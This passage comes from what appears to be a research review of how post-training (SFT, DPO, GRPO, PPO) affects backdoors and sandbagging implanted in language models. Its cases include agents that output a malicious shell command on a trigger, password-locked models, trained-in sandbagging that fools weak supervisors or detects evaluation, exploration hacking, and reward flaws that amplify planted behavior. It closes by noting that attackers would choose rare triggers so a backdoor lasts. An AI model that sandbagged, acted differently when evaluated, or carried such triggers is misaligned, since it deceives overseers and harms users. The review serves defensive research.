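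The 4 billion parameter model's pretraining average of 30.2% Pass@32 is also misleading because the three runs varied widely, with one at 85.0% and another at 1.3%. Pass@32 can be much higher than the per-sample rate, which was at most 11.2% in these runs.

By the rough measure used for the agents in the previous section (learning rate times number of updates), this SFT stage could move a weight by up to 0.45. That is three times the figure for the SFT that eroded most of the password-file backdoors, yet the larger model still gave the malicious command in almost half of its responses to the ordinary-string trigger. Large amounts of clean SFT therefore don't guarantee removal, but the experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The pretrained models, for example, were trained on hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents, while the software agents had about 4,000 exposures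 to poison.

### Control runs

To check that the poison caused the behavior, the researchers trained one clean model of each size through the same pipeline. These models never gave the malicious command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models didn't give it on 300 ordinary shell requests after any post-training stage either. When the trigger in the rare-string tasks was removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, the poisoned models gave the command in at most 0.06% of responses.

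The researchers didn't run the equivalent control for the ordinary-string trigger, which would test the poisoned models on the same requests with an unrelated file path. Those requests ask the model to set up software or machines, and the published example asks for a remote setup script, which is already close to the malicious behavior. The type of request might therefore explain some of the 92.7%, and some of the gap between the two triggers. This doesn't affect the comparison between stages, because the prompts were the same each time.

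### Why DPO left this backdoor alone

Clean DPO left this backdoor's attack success rate almost unchanged, but it reduced that of Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor to near zero. Both teams used Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences, which cover the harmful requests that the jailbreak targets but not which shell command to give in answer to a harmless request.

The explanation also fits *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, where three of four attacks measurably survived SFT and DPO and only the jailbreak didn't. One of the three had no trigger and made the model favor certain products and false facts, behavior that safety preferences don't cover either.

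The amount of training could also matter. DPO on the command-line agents ran for about 220 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, so it could move a weight only about 1/2,000 as far as SFT had. SFT had also already included safe responses from HH-RLHF, so the model had less left to learn from DPO. A longer DPO run might have weakened the backdoor through spillover, but the experiment doesn't test this.

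### GRPO improved the agents

The software agents in the previous section learned little from GRPO, which made the survival of their backdoors hard to interpret. Here the researchers report that GRPO greatly improved the models' command writing compared with SFT. They tested this on the 300 ordinary requests by comparing each answer with a reference command. After GRPO, the poisoned 4 billion parameter models got the first token right in 67.2% of cases and the whole command in 11.5%. The clean model scored 64.6% and 11.9%. (Exact matching is a harsh test, because there are often several correct ways to write a command.)

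With a learning rate of 0.00002 and roughly 250 updates, GRPO could move a weight by up to about 0.005, some 60 times as far as in the software experiment. Even so, the larger model's ASR with the ordinary-string trigger didn't fall on average. The per-sample rate went from 48.3% to 50.9%, so the Pass@32 result didn't mask a large drop. The published averages and ranges imply that the rate rose in at least one of the three runs and fell in at least one, which is consistent with noise and no real effect.

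In the other rows, the per-sample rate tended to fall a little. It dropped by about a fifth for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-string trigger and for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string.

A single extra run gives the clearest sign that GRPO can weaken a backdoor. The researchers pretrained a 1.7 billion parameter model on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger. During GRPO, the backdoor's per-sample rate fell from 5.16% to 2.24%, while Pass@32 fell proportionally less, from 29.4% to 20.8%. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so 32 of them provide less information than 32 independent samples would, but even if all 32 were identical, the drop in the per-sample rate would be about 3.5 standard errors.

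In that run, GRPO more likely weakened the backdoor through spillover than through a direct penalty. The GRPO tasks were clean, and the poisoned models almost never gave the malicious command without the trigger, so GRPO had almost nothing to penalize. But it trained the models on shell tasks, which also make up the rare-string test, so learning to give the right command may have reduced the chance of the malicious one. The setup requests in the ordinary-string test probably resemble the training tasks less, which could be why that backdoor held up better in the larger model. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and a stronger backdoor could also account for the difference.

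In another single run, on a 4 billion parameter model with only 2,500 poisoned documents, Pass@32 instead rose during GRPO, from 0.3% to 1.4%, or from 3 prompts in 1,000 to 14. The rise is 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent, but it is one of more than twenty before-and-after comparisons, and the per-sample rate was still only 0.07% afterwards. As in the software experiment, the evidence for amplification is weak.

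These results come from 32,000 attempts on 200 tasks, compared with 5.3 million responses for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The slight decline in the smaller models could therefore go further in a longer run.

### Model size

With 0.1% poison, the average per-sample ASR after GRPO rose with model size for both triggers. With the ordinary string, it was 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% from the smallest to the largest model, a much larger relative increase than in Pass@32 (13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%). Most of the difference between sizes was already there after SFT, so it mainly reflects how well the models learned the backdoor or kept it through SFT, and only slightly how they responded to RL.

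Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through post-training. The larger models might instead have learned the backdoor better during pretraining, which the test can't rule out because it doesn't measure the backdoor properly at that stage. All three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so differences in the amount of poison can't explain the trend.

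The trend is less regular than the averages suggest. With the ordinary string, Pass@32 after GRPO ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the 1.7 billion parameter model, and from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model. With the rare string, the ranges of the smallest and largest models don't overlap (0.0% to 3.6% and 3.8% to 20.0%), but the middle model's range, 0.3% to 9.4%, overlaps both. The extra runs, in which each model had its own corpus sized in proportion to its parameter count, don't follow the trend. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 after GRPO was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

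The middle result is oddly high, at about five times the 4.0% average for models of the same size that saw ten times as many poisoned documents at a higher concentration. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, but neither explains these results. Each extra result comes from one training run, so chance differences between runs are the simplest explanation. If those differences are that large, three runs per size are too few to show how steeply the ASR rises.

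Other pretraining experiments also found no consistent effect of model size. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, larger models were more vulnerable to an attack that made them repeat their prompts, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size. The German-language backdoor described earlier almost stopped working after SFT in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, even though that model is larger than any of the command-line agents.

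Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable. *Sleeper Agents* gives some support for this, since backdoors survived safety training best in its largest models. But the largest model in the command-line experiment has only 4 billion parameters, and production models also go through much longer RL.

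## Implanted behaviors that change the reward

GRPO left the agents' backdoors largely intact, partly because the training tasks never contained the trigger, so no misbehavior could gain or lose reward. The outcome can differ when the behavior SFT implanted affects the score on the prompts RL trains on. In the earlier formula for the push on a bad response, the behavior's share of the training prompts is then close to 1 and the reward gap isn't zero. The main limit on RL is then whether the model ever samples the higher-reward response.

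### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used SFT to teach a model to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it showed its full ability. This reverses the usual backdoor, in which the trigger brings out the misbehavior. The model does poor work on every prompt without the password, so the misbehavior appears throughout training on ordinary tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether an evaluator without the password could still bring out the hidden ability, which matters when a developer tests a model for dangerous skills.

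The locked models had 7 billion parameters, and on code and math they imitated Pythia-1B. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers tried PPO but found it difficult to get working, so their RL results come from two simpler methods:

- In expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems once each. The researchers keep the best 64 answers, train the model on them with SFT, and repeat the cycle 50 times.
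- In iterated DPO, the model writes two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and DPO trains on the pairs in which one answer scored higher. The researchers ran 12 rounds.

Both learn from the model's own samples, unlike ordinary DPO, so they have the same exploration problem as PPO and GRPO, even though neither is a policy-gradient algorithm.

Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and in explaining the mistake in a faulty program. The methods did worse on math because Pythia-1B is very bad at it, so a model that imitates it produces few correct solutions to reinforce. When the researchers locked a model to output random tokens, RL failed because it had no correct outputs to reinforce.

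Expert iteration depends heavily on the locked model's starting accuracy. If the model gets 10% of the problems right, about 64 of its 640 answers are correct, and the next round trains almost entirely on correct answers. At 1%, about six are correct, and they make up a tenth of the training set. The rest are wrong answers picked at random. A tenth is still ten times the starting rate, so a few rounds could be enough. At 0.1%, there is a 53% chance that none of the 640 answers is correct, in which case the model trains only on wrong answers.

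SFT on good demonstrations avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to find the correct answers itself. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked other subjects, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, restored only part of the ability.

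Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their setup may have made RL's task easier than it would be in practice. They had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so even its poor answers were real attempts at the problem. A model that underperforms for other reasons might give RL less to start from. In a toy experiment with very small models, those that learned the lock while training from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that learned it through later fine-tuning. This suggests that behaviors from pretraining may be harder to remove than those from SFT, though the toy task was far simpler than language.

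### Later work on trained-in underperformance

RL alone has done much worse in more recent experiments, which used models whose underperformance is harder to remove than imitation of a weaker model. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues trained a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by giving plausible but wrong answers. They then tried to restore its ability with supervision from weaker models, which supplied demonstrations for SFT and judgments for RL.

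The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, and the supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The article gives these figures for how much of the model's full performance each kind of training recovered:

| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85% to 94% |
| SFT on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% on math |
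| SFT on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| RL alone | nothing on math in nearly all runs |
| SFT on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, then RL | 88% to 99% |
| The same, but the model could distinguish training from deployment | 36% on math, 60% on science |

RL alone usually failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. These answers earned as much reward as correct ones, or more, so RL did not remove the underperformance. RL on the ten verified answers used an accurate reward, but the model rarely tried a correct answer. Although the supervisor's demonstrations were flawed, SFT on them broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, and RL could then reinforce the correct answers that began to appear.

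A model's average success rate is a poor guide to whether RL can find such answers. Suppose a model gets 10% of its attempts right. If it has a 10% chance on every question, 57% of groups of eight attempts at a question contain a correct answer. But if it always gets one question in ten right and always fails the other nine, no group contains both correct and wrong answers, so GRPO learns nothing.

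The last row of the table shows that this kind of removal can fail when the model can recognize training. The model could learn to answer correctly in training and still underperform in deployment. In some runs, SFT reduced the underperformance and the RL that followed partly restored it. Similarly, penalties during adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* removed the false triggers but left the real one working.

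Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained reasoning models to underperform on chosen tasks by following specific strategies, and the models kept underperforming through RL that rewarded success. SFT on ordinary good examples quickly restored the ability. The 2024 finding that RL can often restore a hidden ability therefore seems to depend on what SFT taught the model to do instead.

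### A hidden bonus for answering in German

RL can also strengthen what SFT implanted, as Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues showed in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on descriptions of ten made-up chatbots, each paraphrased 300 times. The documents about one chatbot, Pangolin, stated that it answers in German, but they contained no examples of it doing so and didn't mention any reward. A control model got the same training without the Pangolin descriptions, which made up less than a tenth of the data.

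The researchers then trained both models using PPO with a KL penalty. The prompts asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence movie review. The reward was

R = sentiment + 10 · German

where sentiment is a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the review is, and German is 1 if the response is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompts gave no hint of the bonus.

After 500 steps, the informed model answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The control learned to write more positive reviews but never found the bonus, and its reward leveled off at about 0.95. Each figure is an average over 50 runs, so lucky seeds don't explain the difference.

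The formula for the push on a response explains the gap. In a closely related test, LLaMA-7B models fine-tuned on these descriptions answered in German about 9% of the time when the prompt named Pangolin. If the informed model started RL at that rate, the push toward German would be 10 × 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.8. If the control answered in German once in a million times (an invented figure, but German is rare in answers to English prompts), its push would be 0.00001. The push toward positive reviews can't exceed 0.25 in the two-response model, because the sentiment score varies by at most 1. The push toward German would therefore dominate the informed model's training but have almost no effect on the control's.

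Berglund and colleagues also tested the informed model on two chatbots that never appeared in the RL prompts. One was Barracuda, whose documents included examples of it answering in French. It did so in 6.1% of responses before RL and at about the same rate throughout training. The same PPO run therefore amplified an implanted behavior that earned reward and preserved another that it never sampled. German responses also became slightly more common for the two other chatbots, but the increase was far smaller than the paper's main text suggests. In the appendix, the increase for Barracuda is about a tenth of Pangolin's, and the increase for the other chatbot is smaller.

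The researchers deliberately built the bonus into the reward, so this isn't clean training in the usual sense. In practice, the equivalent would be a reward with an accidental flaw that the SFT data happened to point toward. The experiment still matters for poisoning because the SFT data contained no example of the behavior that RL later brought out, so a filter that searches for bad responses would have found nothing to remove.

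### Rewarding a model for naming its own trigger

Berglund and colleagues also noticed that training a model on "A is B" doesn't make it more likely to complete "B is" with "A". Later researchers found that this "reversal curse" affects backdoors too. A poisoned model learns to misbehave when it sees the trigger but usually can't say what the trigger is. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach poisoned models to name their own triggers.

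They implanted five backdoors in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters through SFT on 10,000 examples each, 10% or 20% of them poisoned. Two were jailbreaks, and the others made the model write vulnerable code, ignore the limits in its instructions, or produce gibberish. They also trained each model on the same data to predict the prompt from the response. Others had reported that this reversal training helps much larger models name their triggers, but here it had almost no effect on its own.

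The researchers then trained the model with GRPO. In the jailbreak case, the prompt contains a harmful request without the trigger, explains what a backdoor is, and asks the model to propose the likely trigger. To score a proposal, the researchers attach it to ten harmful requests, give these to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and have another language model judge how many of the responses are harmful. Proposals that work get a slightly higher reward if they are short. The researchers don't need to know the true trigger, because the reward depends on whether a proposal activates the backdoor.

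At first almost every proposal gets a reward near zero, so the exploration problem returns. An occasional good proposal helps little, because a single update doesn't raise its probability enough for it to come up again soon. In a test run without a remedy, the correct trigger came up 13 times, but the average reward stalled at around 0.3. If that run used the main settings, with eight proposals for each of 100 prompts over ten passes, that is about one in every 600 proposals.

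Shen and colleagues solved this by replaying good proposals. A proposal goes into a buffer if its reward is above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. If proposals either work completely or not at all, a single success in a group of eight would qualify (2.6 standard deviations above average), as would two successes (1.7 each), but three would not (1.3 each), so the buffer collects rare successes. At each later step, buffer entries replace 10% of the fresh samples. Training is then no longer strictly on-policy, because some samples come from earlier versions of the model. Like supervised training, GRPO with this buffer can repeat a good response without waiting for the model to produce it again.

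With replay, the similarity between the models' proposed triggers and the true ones rose from nearly 0 to between 0.54 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four of the five backdoors, the reward jumped suddenly, in one case within about 20 steps. The learning rate was 0.0000005, the same as at the start of Zhan and colleagues' GRPO run, which hardly changed their software agents' backdoors. Evidently, a short run at a low rate can change a model's behavior a great deal when the reward depends on that behavior. The two runs aren't strictly comparable, though, because Shen and colleagues trained only a small low-rank addition to the weights. Reversal training was also necessary, since GRPO failed without it.

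GRPO did not remove the backdoors, however. For that, the researchers attached the five most promising proposals to prompts, paired them with safe responses, and added about 1,000 such examples to the original poisoned data for another round of SFT. They also tried this with the triggers that the models had proposed before GRPO, which shows how much GRPO contributed. These are the attack success rates:

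| Backdoor | Before the defense | SFT with triggers named before GRPO | SFT with triggers named after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.4% | 71.5% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreak from harmless-looking data | 67.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% |
| Ignoring the limits in its instructions | 85.4% | 86.5% | 4.9% |
| Gibberish | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Vulnerable code | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

The defense cut the ASR by about 73 points on average and changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most one point. But one model lost 16 points and another lost 10 on a test that checks, among other things, whether a model refuses harmless requests. The researchers measured the ASR right after the unlearning, so the results don't show whether the backdoors were erased or only suppressed.

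To use this method, a developer must know what kind of misbehavior to look for, because the judge has to recognize it. The developer also needs the poisoned dataset, because both the reversal training and the final SFT use it, but does not need to know which examples are poisoned. The method therefore suits a developer whose own SFT data were contaminated much better than one who downloaded a poisoned model.

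### When the reward removes a behavior and when it amplifies it

These experiments suggest that RL tends to remove an implanted behavior that lowers reward and amplify one that raises it, provided the model samples both the behavior and an alternative often enough. Sanderson and colleagues' results with poisoned reward models also fit this pattern, since those models mostly produced a high attack success rate only when the supervised fine-tuning data were poisoned too.

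Because of the exploration condition, a behavior that lowers reward is hard for RL to remove from a heavily poisoned model. If the behavior raises reward, light poisoning can be enough for RL to amplify it, because the update in the two-response model is as strong at a 1% rate of the behavior as at 99%. An ASR of 1% after SFT might look like a failed attack, but RL with a flawed reward could still reinforce the behavior.

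GRPO can produce underperformance as well as remove it, depending on what the reward favors. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), GRPO trained a 1.5 billion parameter model to underperform, using a reward that was not clean. The reward favored wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and correct answers otherwise. The model also underperformed when evaluation cues were worded differently from those in training.

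The rule concerns the reward computed in training, which can differ from the quality the developer cares about. Ryd and colleagues' weak supervisors gave high scores to convincing wrong answers, so training did not penalize underperformance that a better judge would have penalized. The rule also does not guarantee the same behavior outside training, since their models that could recognize training behaved differently outside it.

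The evidence for removal is also weaker than the evidence for amplification. Greenblatt et al. used expert iteration and iterated DPO, and Shen et al. removed their backdoors with SFT. RL alone mostly failed against trained-in underperformance in the experiments of Ryd et al. and Jang et al. The evidence for amplification comes from a PPO run with a proper control, but the bonus was ten times the largest reward the model could otherwise earn. A real flaw in a reward would usually add much less reward, and a short run might not amplify the behavior noticeably.

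Finally, the rule is of limited help against a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the behavior. A password lock lowers reward on every ordinary prompt, so training has a chance of removing it. An attacker who wants a backdoor to last would more likely choose a rare trigger and an action that doesn't interfere with the task, like the leaks in the agent experiments.
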